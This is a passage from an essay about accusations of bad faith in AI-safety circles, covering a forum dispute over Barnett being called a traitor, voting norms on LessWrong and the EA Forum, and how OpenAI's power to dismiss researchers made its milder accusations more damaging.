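A second commenter thought the word "meaningfully" left Barnett's statement open to many readings. Barnett said that people were treating a baseless accusation as credible after he had clearly denied it, and he again called this cult-like. The commenter replied that he had only called the statement vague, and had not suggested that Barnett made it vague on purpose. Their exchange resembles the one between Bill and Steve in the Wikipedia essay, where one person responds to a limited criticism as if it were a charge of dishonesty. But Barnett had just been publicly called a traitor, and it must have been hard for him to hear questions from the same community as neutral. He later conceded that "cult-like" had probably inflamed the discussion more than it clarified it, and promised to be more careful.

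The best defence of Barnett came from other commenters. One pointed out that he had spent at least two and a half years arguing publicly and at length against slowing AI down, so he couldn't have betrayed a cause he had never joined. Another went through the dictionary definitions and concluded that Barnett wasn't a sell-out either, since he believed the company was good for the world, or at least not bad for it. These arguments answer the charge of disloyalty well, but they don't settle whether the founders owed anything to Epoch's funders. One commenter admitted that the conditions of the grants were unclear. Another suggested that people may have a duty, for a limited time, not to work against those who gave them significant support, though he doubted that it applied to Barnett.

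Some people sided with Elmore, or at least declined to condemn her. One said she had put into words what many people felt. Another argued that founding a company is an act, and that a community can tolerate any argument without having to tolerate everything people do. This distinction is fair, and it applies whether or not Barnett is sincere.

Elmore was a dissenter too. Several commenters called her views fringe, said she often broke the community's norms, or insisted she didn't speak for them. Others replied that she had organised effective altruists at Harvard, written an influential post on the forum and changed her career on the movement's principles. One thought she had knowingly given up influence because she found the movement too constraining for what saving humanity required. The same group was judging two of its own members, Barnett, who wanted AI faster, and Elmore, who wanted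 it stopped. Some people used Elmore's low standing as a reason to discount what she said, which is no better an argument than discounting Barnett because he owns part of an AI company.

The forums' rules could not have resolved this. The Effective Altruism Forum has long asked its users to stay civil, avoid sneering and, in general, assume good faith. LessWrong's guidelines have put more weight on reasoning, asking people to explain rather than persuade and to get curious about what the other person is thinking when they disagree. Such rules formally apply to everyone equally, but only to what they write on the forum, and Elmore had made her accusation on X. So Barnett and the people questioning him had to meet a standard of courtesy that didn't cover the insult that started the argument.

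Votes also matter on both sites, and established members have more voting power than newcomers. An outsider who breaks an unwritten norm can therefore lose readers without breaking a rule or a moderator stepping in. When Barnett's score had fallen to −1, one reader asked others not to push it lower. The reader found his defence entirely unpersuasive but thought it deserved a hearing. The request did more for Barnett than an instruction to assume good faith could have, since people can vote a comment down even when they are quite sure its author is sincere.

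### When the judge can also punish

In these disputes, the harm an accusation did depended less on its wording than on what the accuser could do next. The harshest word anyone used was "traitor", and it did Barnett little visible harm. He could reply at once, other people asked for evidence, and some who disagreed with him about AI defended him. OpenAI's language was much milder. Kwon said only that Musk might be behind the non-profits, and the company didn't call the three researchers liars in its statement about them. Yet Johnston could not get insurance, and the researchers lost their jobs.

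Powerful accusers can also impose a burden or penalty before the accused has a chance to respond. Calvin had to find a lawyer before he could dispute OpenAI's suspicion about Encode. Korbak learned of the complaint against him in the meeting that ended with a security guard taking his badge. A presumption of good faith is supposed to make the accuser produce evidence first, but it does little for someone who learns of the accusation only when they are being penalized.

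The error-cost rule shows why a powerful accuser may punish too readily even if it is honest. Suppose a company thinks that wrongly dismissing a loyal researcher would do it 1 unit of harm, and that keeping one who leaks secrets would do it 5. It should then dismiss anyone it thinks is more than 17% likely to be a leaker. But a wrongly dismissed researcher loses a career, colleagues may stop talking to auditors, and the public may never hear about a danger. If those losses bring the total harm of a wrongful dismissal to 10, the threshold rises to 10/15, or about 67%. The company can reason correctly from its own losses and still act on far too little evidence, because other people bear most of the harm when it dismisses someone wrongly.

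A conference or forum that makes a sceptic unwelcome does much less damage than OpenAI's demands to the non-profits, but its decisions are harder to contest. OpenAI had to put its demands in writing, and a court could review them. Nobody told Salvaggio that he had failed a test, so he had nothing to appeal.

The magistrate judge in Musk's case, who had no stake in the dispute, limited what OpenAI could look into without having to decide who was sincere. Employers can't go to court before every dismissal, and a company with real secrets sometimes has to cut off a person's access the same day. It could still suspend the person on full pay, put the complaint in writing and have someone outside the company review it before the dismissal becomes final. The three researchers addressed their letter to committees that oversee safety at OpenAI, but those committees belong to the company, and the researchers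 had already gone by the time the committees received it.
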